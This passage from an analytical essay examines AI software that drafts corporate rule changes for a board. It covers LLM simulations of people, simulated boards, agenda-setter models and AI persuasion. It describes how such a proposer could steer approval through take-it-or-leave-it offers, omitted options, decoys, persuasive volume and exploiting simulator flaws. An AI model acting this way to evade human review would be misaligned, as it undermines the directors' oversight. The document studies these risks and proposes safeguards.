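Other contradictions appear only in certain circumstances. Changing the charter's dividend formula from 10 per cent of net profit to 1 per cent of sales would work in a good year. But in a year with high sales, no recent profit and no surplus, the new formula would require a dividend that the directors could not lawfully declare. Or one board policy might require every contract above $75,000 to go to the board, while another lets the plant manager sign for emergency repairs at any price. They conflict only when an emergency repair costs more than $75,000.

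To find such cases, software has to search combinations of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations, but programs called solvers can often find a contradictory one, or prove that none exists, without trying them all.

The proof covers only the rules in the program, as somebody chose to code them. If the company's loan agreement requires board approval for purchases above $60,000 and nobody has coded the agreement, a limit of $75,000 will pass the check. A rule can also be foolish without contradicting any higher rule, as a spending limit of $5 million might be.

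### Replaying past decisions

Last year the example company signed 1,000 contracts, of which 120 exceeded the $50,000 limit and went to the board. Software now proposes raising the limit to $75,000 for all the company's managers. A replay applies the new limit to the same 1,000 contracts and finds 70 above it, so it predicts that the board will have 70 to approve instead of 120.

The replay also identifies the 50 contracts that the board would no longer see, and these are more useful than the totals. If the directors approved all 50 without a question, their review probably added little. If they rejected four and negotiated a better price on six, the company would lose those improvements under the higher limit.

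Company archives contain only the decisions people made, as Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *MiniCorp*, a paper on a simulated online retailer run by AI agents. If the board turned down a $60,000 machine last year, nobody knows whether it would have paid for itself.

The archive also reflects how managers behaved under the old rule. The orders that the plant manager split appear as separate purchases, and a replay treats them as unrelated. Managers may also have given up on purchases they expected the board to refuse, which would have left no record. So last year's 1,000 contracts aren't quite the ones the company would have signed under a $75,000 limit.

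### When behaviour changes with the rule

Suppose managers respond to the new limit by splitting 20 of the 70 large contracts into two parts, each below $75,000. The board then sees only 50. The table does not account for any contracts that managers split last year.

| | $50,000 limit | $75,000 limit, according to the replay | $75,000 limit, with 20 contracts split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts the board reviews | 120 | 70 | 50 |
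| Contracts managers sign alone | 880 | 930 | 970 |
| Contracts on record | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Purchases above $75,000 that bypass the board | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A higher limit could encourage splitting. A $140,000 contract needs three parts to stay under $50,000 but only two to stay under $75,000, so splitting it becomes less trouble and harder to spot.

The replay's mistake is an example of the Lucas critique. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas objected that forecasters predicted the effects of government policy by estimating how people had behaved in the past and assuming they would behave the same way under a new policy. But people take policy into account when they decide what to do, so a new policy can change their behaviour. The classic example is the historical link between higher inflation and lower unemployment. Governments seemed to be able to reduce unemployment by allowing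 higher inflation, but once people expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the link weakened.

Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on people's underlying preferences and constraints instead of on past patterns, as Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) explains. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* takes the more modest approach of keeping the existing forecasting models but letting people's expectations adjust to each simulated policy.

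A company could apply the same idea to its managers. Suppose waiting for the board costs a manager $2,000, and getting caught splitting a contract costs $20,000 in lost bonus. Splitting a contract into three takes $600 worth of effort and carries a 10 per cent chance of discovery, so the expected cost is $2,600 and the manager waits. Splitting it in two takes $300 worth of effort and carries a 5 per cent chance, so the expected cost is $1,300 and the manager splits it. If auditors raised the chance of discovery back to 10 per cent, the expected cost of splitting it in two would be $2,300 and the manager would wait again.

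These figures are invented, and a company would struggle to estimate the real ones. But the model suggests an option that the replay can't, which is to raise the limit and also check for split contracts more often.

### How well language models predict people

Researchers have begun to simulate people with language models. They give each AI agent a role, aims and information, introduce a new rule and record what the agents do. This seems to address the Lucas critique, since the agents respond to the rule itself. *LLM Economist* (2025), which simulates tax policy, claims to mitigate the critique by having its simulated people vote periodically on who sets the taxes. But simulated people can still respond to a new rule differently from real people.

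*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how sensitive such agents are to rules. Four simulated buyers and four sellers traded under five sets of rules, with the same values and costs each time. They achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains when a central process matched all the bids and offers, but only 56.4 per cent when random pairs bargained.

The results also depended on the model. In a continuous auction, where traders arrive one at a time and can accept offers already made, GPT-5 achieved 89.1 per cent of the gains and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 35.2 per cent. Under central matching, Gemini achieved all of them. A company simulating a new rule might therefore reach opposite conclusions with different models. Chupilkin's experiment had no human traders for comparison, so it doesn't show which model was closer to real behaviour.

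Comparisons with people give mixed results. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78 per cent accuracy. Their method was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. It may therefore predict contract splitting poorly, since that depends on what colleagues tolerate and on the manager's conscience. Some of the published results may also have been in the models' training data.

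*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to validate such simulations. In the largest it cites, covering 156 studies, language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people. But the models also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83 per cent of cases where people had shown none. If a single model had both rates, its prediction that a new rule would change behaviour would be nearly worthless, because the model would predict a change about equally often whether or not the rule had an effect.

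A simulation can also look realistic and still get the effect of a change wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly worse than simple regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4.

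The errors were largest for what people did rather than what they believed. The correlation between beliefs and actions was only 0.11 among the real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulations, depending on the prompt. Real managers can sincerely support a spending limit and still split contracts to get around it when they are in a hurry, but simulated managers may be too consistent to do that. Li and Ji used small, older models, so current ones may predict effects better, but a company would still have to test that.

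Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to rerun a large experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The best of nine models roughly reproduced how cooperation fell and then levelled off. But on one of the two networks, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.069 among the agents and 0.170 among people. If two managers at the example company account for all 20 split contracts, a simulation might get the total right but spread the contracts across everyone, which would lead the board to rewrite a rule when it should have spoken to the two managers.

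*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that agents are less averse to losses than people and give more weight to immediate rewards. A simulated manager might therefore split too many contracts, because it would weigh a lost bonus too lightly and getting a pump today too heavily.

Direct evidence about companies is scarce. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) explains that outsiders rarely see a firm's internal decisions, that its records are incomplete, and that nobody can easily test what would have happened otherwise. It therefore doesn't present its simulator as an exact copy of any real organisation. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) reports that simulated chief executives, built from real executives' communications, showed moral reasoning similar to that of human participants. But a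 chief executive's communications may be a poor guide to how they vote in private.

For now, simulations are better at suggesting how people might respond than at predicting how many will. Hullman and colleagues similarly distinguish between using simulations to explore ideas and using them to confirm a result. Simulated managers might split contracts, lease a machine instead of buying it, or label a routine repair as an emergency. The board could close these loopholes before it raises the limit, but it shouldn't rely on a forecast of exactly 20 split contracts.

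### Simulated boards and flawed proposals

A company could also have simulated directors vote on a draft before the real ones do. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the attitudes given to the simulated directors. The paper studies whether AI systems favour people who trust AI, and how a board filled with such people affects a company's decisions.

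The first experiment, on hiring, used 566 real CVs, with each introduction rewritten so that the candidate sounded trusting of AI, sceptical of it, neutral, or unconcerned with it. When seven language models chose between versions of the same CV, all seven preferred the trusting version to the sceptical one, by 42 to 81 percentage points. When the models compared different candidates, the margin shrank to between 0.5 and 19 points, so differences in qualifications usually mattered much more than attitude to AI.

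For the boardroom experiment, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote 77 short business proposals. Some were sound, while others were persuasive but contained a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations, inconsistent arithmetic or unlimited permission for unsafe actions. Some proposed handing executive decisions to AI agents, and others concerned ordinary operations. Each proposal appeared twice, once labelled as written by AI and once as written by a human, making 154 in total.

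Each board had five simulated members who shared the same attitude to AI and decided by majority vote. Every board received the same AI-written analysis of each proposal.

| Board's attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% |
| Unconcerned with AI | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The trusting board approved 64 of the 74 flawed proposals and the sceptical board approved 11, but the sceptical board approved as many sound proposals as the trusting board did. The trusting board approved every flawed proposal to hand decisions to AI, compared with 72 per cent of those about ordinary operations. Mao and colleagues worry that this could reinforce itself, with AI screening producing boards that trust AI, which then give AI more authority.

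The experiment is weak evidence about human directors. The sceptical members were instructed to favour manual verification, so it isn't surprising that they caught more flaws. GPT-4o wrote the proposals, checked the labels, analysed the proposals and cast every vote. Mao and colleagues say that the agents are not faithful models of human behaviour. Five copies of one model miss mostly the same flaws, so their majority vote is much weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be.

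The study is stronger evidence about how well simulated boards test proposals. A few sentences of instructions moved the approval rate for flawed proposals from 15 to 86 per cent. Whoever writes those sentences can largely decide whether a flawed proposal passes, perhaps without realising it. Even the board whose members were unconcerned with AI approved about half of the fatally flawed proposals. Current models may catch more of them, but a company should plant known flaws in some test proposals before relying on a simulated board's approval.

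### Choosing what counts as success

A test can't show that a $75,000 limit is better than a $50,000 one until someone decides what "better" means. If the aim is to send fewer contracts to the board, splitting contracts to stay under the new limit makes the change look more successful than predicted, because 50 contracts reach the board instead of 70. Having no limit would score best on that measure, because no contracts would go to the board.

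A more sensible measure would weigh directors' time and delays against wasted spending, but the result depends on the weights. Suppose each board review costs $1,000 in time and delay, and a contract of $50,000 to $75,000 wastes an extra $800 on average if the board doesn't review it. Exempting 50 such contracts a year would save the company $10,000. If the average waste were $1,200, the same change would lose $10,000.

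People will also disagree about what the measure should include. The plant manager has to deal with the delays, while the preferred shareholders' dividend depends on profit. Choosing the measure is therefore a governance decision, and the board should make it rather than whoever sets up the software. The board should also approve later changes to the measure, because such changes can affect which drafts reach the board even if nobody edits a rule.

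Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The number of contracts reaching the board may be a reasonable guide to its workload. But if the head of purchasing earns a bonus for reducing that number, she has a reason to overlook split contracts. If she does, the number falls while large purchases escape review. This can happen even if the spending limit stays the same, whereas the Lucas critique concerns what happens when the rule changes.

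Software can cause the same problem even when no one intends to deceive. Li and Ji chose the prompt that made simulated answers most realistic, as a company might if it couldn't observe the true effects. This made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases, and in the worst case the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Zeng and colleagues describe a related danger, simulator overfitting, in which agents learn to exploit flaws in a simulation. If drafting software tries a thousand spending limits in a simulator, the limit that scores best may be the one that benefits most from the simulator's mistakes.

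### Trials, independent checks and forecasts

The most direct response to these problems is a small trial. The board could raise the limit for a randomly chosen fifth of the managers for six months and compare them with the rest. The trial would be a change to the rule, so it would need the board's approval. In *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) propose simulating a company's own employees before a workplace change, but as a way to improve real pilots, not replace them.

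A mid-sized company will struggle to learn much from totals alone, because a fifth of its managers would sign only about seven contracts above $75,000 in six months. If they split two of them, the board would see five, and that drop could easily be due to chance. The company should look for split contracts directly, for example by having an auditor check for several orders placed with the same supplier.

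A trial can also be too small to change behaviour. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that forecasts based on past behaviour remain useful when a policy change is modest and brief, because the public would take a long time to notice it. The argument is weaker here because managers learn about a new limit as soon as the company announces it. Where the argument does hold, the trial can't show how managers would respond to a permanent change.

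Hullman and colleagues recommend combining a small human sample with a larger simulated one. In the simplest version, researchers measure the simulation's error for the people they observed and correct the whole forecast by that amount. Suppose a simulation predicts that managers will split 10 per cent of large contracts, both overall and in the trial. If managers in the trial actually split 25 per cent, the corrected overall forecast is 25 per cent. This works only if the managers in the trial resemble the others, and a trial with only a handful of contracts would still leave a wide margin of error.

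Someone independent of the proposer should run the tests. Otherwise the software that drafted the $75,000 limit can also choose the cases, the measure and the simulated managers' instructions. A model from another supplier helps, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. It would be better for an internal auditor to choose the cases and run several models, with the test methods open to outside inspection, as Vaid and Whillans propose for workplace simulations.

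The evaluator should also disclose its assumptions. For example, it could show the directors that the board would review 70 contracts if managers split none, 50 if they split 20 and 30 if they split 40. Showing all three figures is more honest than giving a single forecast, and it lets the directors see which assumption to question. Vaid and Whillans suggest following the example of clinical trials, where researchers register their methods and publish results whether or not they are favourable. But a company shouldn't publish everything to its staff, because managers who know exactly how auditors look for split orders can avoid detection.

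Finally, the company should record each forecast before the vote and compare it with what happens. It would have to allow for changes in the business. If it signs 1,200 contracts next year instead of 1,000, the replay's 7 per cent implies 84 board approvals, not 70. It should also forecast the number of split contracts, or it may mistake a fall in approvals for a success.

Most companies change their spending limits too rarely to build a long record this way. They can learn more quickly from past changes, which Vaid and Whillans also recommend. If the example company raised its limit from $40,000 to $50,000 in 2022, the evaluator could give the software only records from before the increase and have it predict what followed. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a similar method, tuning simulated people on one set of human data and testing them on related but different data. If the software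 can't predict how managers responded to the last increase, the directors have little reason to trust its forecast for the next one.

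## How the proposer influences what humans approve

A board can't choose an option that nobody proposed, however carefully it tests the proposals it receives. A critic of the approval gate can therefore argue that whoever writes the proposals governs, even if others hold all the votes. The strength of this objection depends on how far a proposer can move the result away from what the directors want. Two economic models help answer that question, one for a board that knows exactly what it wants and one for a board that knows too little to choose for itself.

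### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Suppose the plant manager's spending limit is $100,000 instead of $50,000. The directors think $200,000 would be ideal, and they dislike a limit above that as much as one equally far below it. They therefore prefer anything between $100,000 and $300,000 to the present limit. The software's instructions are to reduce purchasing delays, and a limit of $400,000 scores best on that measure.

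The present limit is $100,000, and the directors want $200,000. If they can only say yes or no, the software does best to propose just under $300,000. The directors approve this because it is slightly closer to what they want than the present limit is, but it leaves them almost no better off. If they could amend the proposal, they would change the figure to $200,000 and approve that.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled the proposer's influence in local referendums in the United States, where an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote on it. They call this official the agenda setter. The agenda setter alone decides what goes to a vote, and so has no rivals. Earlier theory had predicted that majority voting would produce the budget the median voter likes best, but that prediction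 relied on rival candidates competing to offer it.

Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that the setter's power depends on what happens if voters reject the proposal. The worse that fallback is for voters, the more they will accept to avoid it. The table applies this result to the spending limit and, like Romer and Rosenthal, counts a tie as a yes.

| Present limit | New limit if the board can only say yes or no | New limit if the board may amend the proposal |
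|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| $150,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| $250,000 | No proposal, so still $250,000 | No proposal to amend, so still $250,000 |

The top row shows how a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses unless the board renews it, can weaken human control even though nothing continues without a fresh decision. If the plant manager's limit falls to zero whenever the board fails to renew it, the directors will accept almost any limit to keep the plant running, so the software can get the full $400,000 approved. Romer and Rosenthal made the same argument about proposals in Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. They expected these reviews to strengthen the agencies that wrote the budgets, at least for programmes that most legislators wanted to keep.

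In the bottom row, the limit is already higher than the directors would like. They would cut it to $200,000, but the software never proposes a cut because that would increase delays. The directors' right to amend proposals doesn't help here because they have no proposal to amend. Over several years, this could push a company's rules in one direction even if the directors judged every proposal well.

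The example treats the board as one person. With nine directors present, a proposal needs five votes, so the software could estimate the highest limit each director would accept and propose the fifth highest. If only five directors attend, the proposal needs three votes. If the software also chose the date of the vote, it could wait for a meeting where most of the directors present favour high limits.

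Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote, full turnout and a setter who knows exactly what the voters want. Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), considers uncertain turnout and a series of elections. Repeated votes probably help a board. Directors who meet every month can reject $300,000 and see whether the software proposes less, though the old limit stays in force for another month. But software that records every vote would also gradually learn what each director will accept, so the assumption that the setter knows the voters' preferences could become more realistic.

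### How often boards see alternatives

Boards received single-option proposals long before software could write them. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) analysed the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. According to the NBER's summary of the study, the minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 2,459 decisions or updates. The boards saw only one option in 99 per cent of cases and disagreed with the chief executive in 3.3 per cent.

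Many of these items were updates, which don't normally come with alternatives, and this partly explains the 99 per cent. The rarity of disagreement is also hard to interpret. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters never reject anything because the setter knows what they will accept and never asks for more. A board that almost always says yes may therefore be satisfied with the proposals, or it may be getting the least it will tolerate.

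However, these boards asked for more information on 8 per cent of the issues and took some initiative of their own on 8.1 per cent. In 63 per cent of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's position. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe boards as active monitors in the published version, *What do boards really do?* (2013). Eleven companies with the same large shareholder are a narrow sample, but the study suggests that directors sometimes push back and rarely compare different versions of a proposal.

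### Formal and real authority

Directors can choose any limit they like, but they often don't know which would be best. This differs from the problem facing Romer and Rosenthal's voters, who know what they want but can't get it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model the directors' situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their examples include a board that oversees managers, and they remark that top executives often dominate boards that formally outrank them.

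In the model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because at least one of the projects would be a disaster and she would rather approve his choice than pick blindly. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead.

With the board as the superior and the software as the subordinate, the board's expected benefit is:

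EB + (1 − E)eαB

Here B is the board's benefit from its best choice, E is the chance that the board is informed, and e is the chance that the proposer is. The proposer's preferred choice gives the board only a fraction α of B on average, so α measures how far their interests agree. The first term covers the cases where the board knows enough to choose for itself, and the second covers those where it relies on the proposer. The formula leaves out the effort of becoming informed, which Aghion and Tirole subtract separately.

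Suppose B is 100, the software is always informed (e = 1), α is 0.8 and the board is informed one time in ten (E = 0.1). The board's expected benefit is then 10 + 72 = 82, out of a possible 100. The board does well even though it has little real authority, since the software's choice prevails nine times in ten while the board keeps all the formal authority.

In one version of the model, α is the chance that the board and the software have the same favourite option. Out of 100 decisions, the board would then make 10 itself and approve the software's choice in the other 90. It would have chosen the same option in 72 of those 90 cases and would gain nothing from the other 18. A critic could cite the 90 approvals, while a defender could cite the 72 matching choices.

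The model also shows why a board might reasonably stop studying proposals. If the directors worked harder and became informed two times in ten, their expected benefit would rise from 82 to 84. Without a proposer, the same effort would raise it from 10 to 20. The better the software and the closer its aims are to the board's, the less the directors gain from finding things out for themselves.

That reasoning holds only while α stays at 0.8. If a new version of the software served the board's interests half as well (α = 0.4), the expected benefit would fall from 82 to 46. The directors would then have a strong reason to study the proposals, but they would have to notice the change first. They are informed only one time in ten. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed and known to both sides, so their model leaves out this danger.

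Aghion and Tirole also assume that people know either everything about the options or nothing, whereas a real director might know enough to see that $300,000 is too high without knowing the right figure. Their main argument for giving subordinates more freedom is that a closely supervised subordinate makes less effort because his superior is more likely to overrule him. This argument is much weaker for software, which doesn't produce fewer ideas when a board rejects its drafts, so directors can scrutinise a program more closely than they would a manager.

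### Conflicts of interest behind the software

Both models assume that the proposer's aims differ from the board's. In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, Enriques and Zetzsche (2019) argue against the hope that software could avoid this problem because it has no career to advance or bonus to protect. They use "tech nirvana fallacy" to mean predicting that technology will take over corporate governance, and even replace the board, by comparing perfect machines with failure-prone humans. A fair comparison would use the machines that companies actually buy, which somebody has to choose and set up.

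Their central claim is that when a company automates its governance, conflicts of interest move to whoever selects and controls the technology, because that person determines whose interests it serves. At the example company, the head of purchasing might choose the software and tell the supplier what to measure. If she finds board reviews a nuisance, she can ask for a program that reduces delays, and it will recommend higher limits even though nobody told it to. The supplier is unlikely to object, because she decides whether to renew its contract.

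This can happen without anyone having a selfish motive. Enriques and Zetzsche cite an algorithm that placed advertisements for courses in science and engineering. Its designers meant it to treat men and women alike, but it maximised views for its budget, and because advertisements cost more to show to women, it showed them to more men. An instruction to reduce purchasing delays could bias a company's rules in the same unplanned way.

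Enriques and Zetzsche wrote before modern language models, and some of the technical limits they list are out of date. For instance, they doubted that an algorithm built on yes-or-no rules could handle cases that call for discretion, and current systems don't work that way. But their argument about conflicts of interest applies, as they say themselves, even where algorithms are well programmed and effectively replace human judgement. More capable software would optimise the head of purchasing's measure more effectively.

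The argument has a gap because it assumes that whoever controls the software determines its goals. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI agent's goals also come from training that nobody fully controls. A board could therefore choose its software without any conflict of interest and still get a proposer whose goals differ from the board's.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Romer and Rosenthal treat voters' preferences as fixed, but a proposer can also try to change them. The best evidence on how well AI does this comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people in Britain took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after chatting with an AI system or a human who argued for it. The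 chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI system or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. AI nevertheless shifted opinions further than every group did.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
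| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 |

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap vanished only when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. Normally it sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that its advantage came mostly from the volume of information. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people largely couldn't tell them apart.

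In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Directors should be harder to persuade than these participants. They can take days over a decision, question the people involved and argue with colleagues they know. They are also accountable for the result, whereas the participants had at most £1 at stake. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). The AI systems in the experiments also had instructions to persuade, which a company could leave out.

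Board papers also favour the proposer because they are dense factual text, the kind of persuasion AI did best at. Knowing that software wrote a paper may not make a director more sceptical. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, its effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring for elections, where people have time to change their minds before they vote, but less so for a company, where a rule stays in force even after the people who approved it are no longer persuaded. A director who agreed to a $300,000 limit in March may think it absurd by December, but the limit will remain until somebody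 proposes a lower one.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a real board, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Even a small effect would matter, because it adds to the power of a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a persuasive paper moved the directors' ideal limit from $200,000 to $220,000, the highest limit the software could get them to accept over the present $100,000 would rise from $300,000 to $340,000.

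### Amendments and rival proposals

The simplest remedy is to let the board amend proposals. In the first example, the board would cut the new limit from nearly $300,000 to $200,000. The directors of the example company already have this power over spending limits and bylaws, but the procedure can discourage them from using it. If an amended draft must be retested and wait for the next meeting, choosing $200,000 delays the decision by a month, and some directors will settle for the higher limit. The company could avoid this delay by having the software rerun its tests during the meeting on any figure a director suggests.

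Shareholders can only accept or reject the amendment to the dividend formula that the board has approved. This makes the board the agenda setter, and software that drafts the amendment influences both the board's vote and the shareholders'.

A right to amend also does little for directors who don't know what to change. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that is informed one time in ten could rewrite every proposal but would still do better to approve most of them. The right also doesn't protect a board that the software has persuaded, because directors who now think $220,000 is ideal will amend the proposal to $220,000.

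Rival proposers can help with both problems, since each has a reason to point out what the other left out. Romer and Rosenthal ask whether competition to set the agenda would restore the median voter's choice or leave the setter with some monopoly power, but they don't answer. For the spending limit, the answer depends on what the rivals want. Suppose the internal auditor can also make proposals and would like the limit to stay near $100,000. If the software proposes $300,000, the auditor can win with $110,000 because it is slightly closer to the directors' ideal. The software can then win with $280,000, the auditor with $130,000, and so on until both propose about $200,000.

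A second program with the same aim would be much less useful. If its best-scoring limit were $350,000, it would not counter a proposal of $300,000 with a lower one, because a lower limit would also score worse on its own measure. A company that buys systems from two suppliers and tells both to reduce delays may therefore get very little competition between them. It should give the second system a different job, such as finding the lowest limit at which the plant still runs smoothly. Even then, the directors have twice as much to read, so rival proposals are better kept for important changes, such as a new quorum.

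### Proposals from people

If every proposer would rather keep the limit at $250,000, neither amendments nor rivals solve the problem in the bottom row of the first table. Somebody who wants a lower limit has to be able to start the process, so any director should be able to put a rule on the agenda and have the software draft the change she asks for, tested and presented to the same standard as its own proposals. Otherwise her one-page note will compete with the software's polished paper full of figures.

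Directors may not use this right often. The Israeli boards took the initiative on about one issue in twelve, and directors who rely on the software for information won't know about problems it doesn't report. The company could schedule a yearly review in which a director and someone from the plant go through the rules before seeing any of the software's proposals. The existing rules should stay in force during the review, because letting them lapse would bring back the weak fallback that makes sunset clauses risky.

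### Disclosing the options the software rejected

A company could also require the software to show directors the options it evaluated but didn't propose. On its own, this helps little if the board can only say yes or no, because directors who already know they want $200,000 gain little from seeing it on a list of rejected options. It is more useful to directors who can amend a proposal but don't know what to ask for. They would learn far more from a page comparing limits of $150,000, $200,000, $250,000 and $300,000 than from a recommendation of $300,000 with ten reasons in its favour.

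The proposer usually controls the list of options. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may do better by withholding information that would help his superior decide. The better informed he is, the more he has to lose by telling her, because he could otherwise expect to get his own way. If he is always informed, he gains from helping her only if their interests coincide completely. A program may also come to leave out whatever tends to lead to rejections if its supplier tunes it to get its proposals approved, though being well informed does not by itself make it do so.

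A proposer can also meet the requirement with decoys. Rejected limits of $20,000 and $2 million would make $300,000 look moderate. The board should therefore fix the list of options in advance, for example every $50,000 step between the present limit and $400,000, plus one option below the present limit. The software should also log every draft it produces. Few directors will read a thousand drafts, but an auditor can search the log for a good option that the board never saw.

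The persuasion experiments also suggest limiting the proposal's length, though the evidence is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and speed together, and their participants were chatting rather than reading papers. Even with these limits, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points, so a two-page limit would not make a proposal neutral. It would leave fewer claims to check, and the rest of the evidence could go in an appendix for the auditor.

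### Who chooses the proposer

If Enriques and Zetzsche are right, the directors also need to control which software makes the proposals and what it is designed to optimise. They recommend that companies set up a technology committee or widen the remit of an existing one, which typically deals with cybersecurity and other operational risks. They would also require companies to disclose how they govern this technology. At the example company, such a committee could choose the supplier and approve the measure that the software optimises.

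The committee would need members who understand the software well enough to question the supplier, and a mid-sized company may not have any. Directors who can't judge the technology would probably ask the head of purchasing which product to buy, who would then have real authority over the choice. An outside adviser could help, as long as the supplier doesn't pay the adviser a commission.

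## When human approval is a real decision

A board can choose its drafting software carefully and still sign whatever it drafts. A director who clicks "approve" without reading the draft has arguably met the human approval requirement in the example company's fourth rule. The rule protects the company only if it also defines what counts as an approval.

### Five conditions

An approval is a real decision when the approver understands the change, has time to consider it, can refuse it without penalty, can be shown to be the authorised person, and approves exactly what will take effect.

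| Condition | What its absence looks like |
|---|---|
| Understanding | A director approves a new definition of "purchase" as a bit of tidying up, without realising that it lets managers split orders |
| Time | Forty drafts reach the directors an hour before the meeting |
| Freedom to refuse | An officer who rejects a draft has to write a better one by Friday |
| Authority | An email in a director's name approves a lower quorum, but somebody else sent it |
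| Exactness | The directors sign a limit of $60,000 and the purchasing system receives $600,000 |

A director can understand a change without reading its code. If she approves a higher spending limit, she should be able to say what happens to a $58,000 order under the old and new limits, and give a reason the change might be a mistake. Delaware directors already have a duty to inform themselves. The law firm Fasken, reviewing recent legal and business scholarship, relays a warning that directors must not outsource judgement to systems they don't sufficiently understand.

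The penalty for refusing may be small and unintended. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, an officer with a long queue has a reason to approve. She has a stronger reason if her boss chose the software and treats every rejection as a delay.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two related requirements for human oversight, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. The company's software would fail this requirement if the same draft came back every month after the board had explained why it refused a $60,000 limit. Tracing means that the behaviour leads back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A company would fail this requirement if the only name on an approval belonged to a temporary clerk who had no power to stop the change.

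Software can check who signed a change and what they signed, but it can't easily check whether they understood the change, had enough time or felt free to refuse. A company can therefore end up with valid signatures on changes that nobody considered.

### The arithmetic of volume

A company that treats edits to prompts and thresholds as changes to its rules may have many changes to approve. Suppose the example company's board delegates approval of the minor ones to the head of finance, and the software sends her 40 a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take her 6 hours 40 minutes. If she has only an hour, she can spend 90 seconds on each.

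To see how many harmful proposals skimming might miss, consider a company with 1,000 proposals a year, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose careful review catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and skimming catches 20 per cent. These rates are illustrative, and the real ones would depend on the reviewer and on how well the harm was hidden.

| | Time per proposal | Hours a year | Harmful changes stopped | Harmful changes let through |
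|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 10 minutes | 167 | 8 | 2 |
| Skimming | 1 minute | 17 | 2 | 8 |

Careful review takes 150 more hours and stops six more harmful changes, which is 25 hours per change. That time is easily justified if one of the six would have let two directors rewrite the bylaws, but hard to defend if all six concerned the rounding of an inflation index.

More proposals would mean more harmful approvals, even if the reviewer stays careful. At 40 proposals a day, the company would have about 10,000 in a 250-day working year. If 1 per cent were harmful, a careful reviewer would approve 20 of those 100 and spend nearly 1,700 hours on the year's reviews, roughly a full-time job.

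The head of finance also couldn't use her record to prove that she reviewed proposals carefully. When only 10 proposals in 1,000 are harmful, someone who approves everything makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time.

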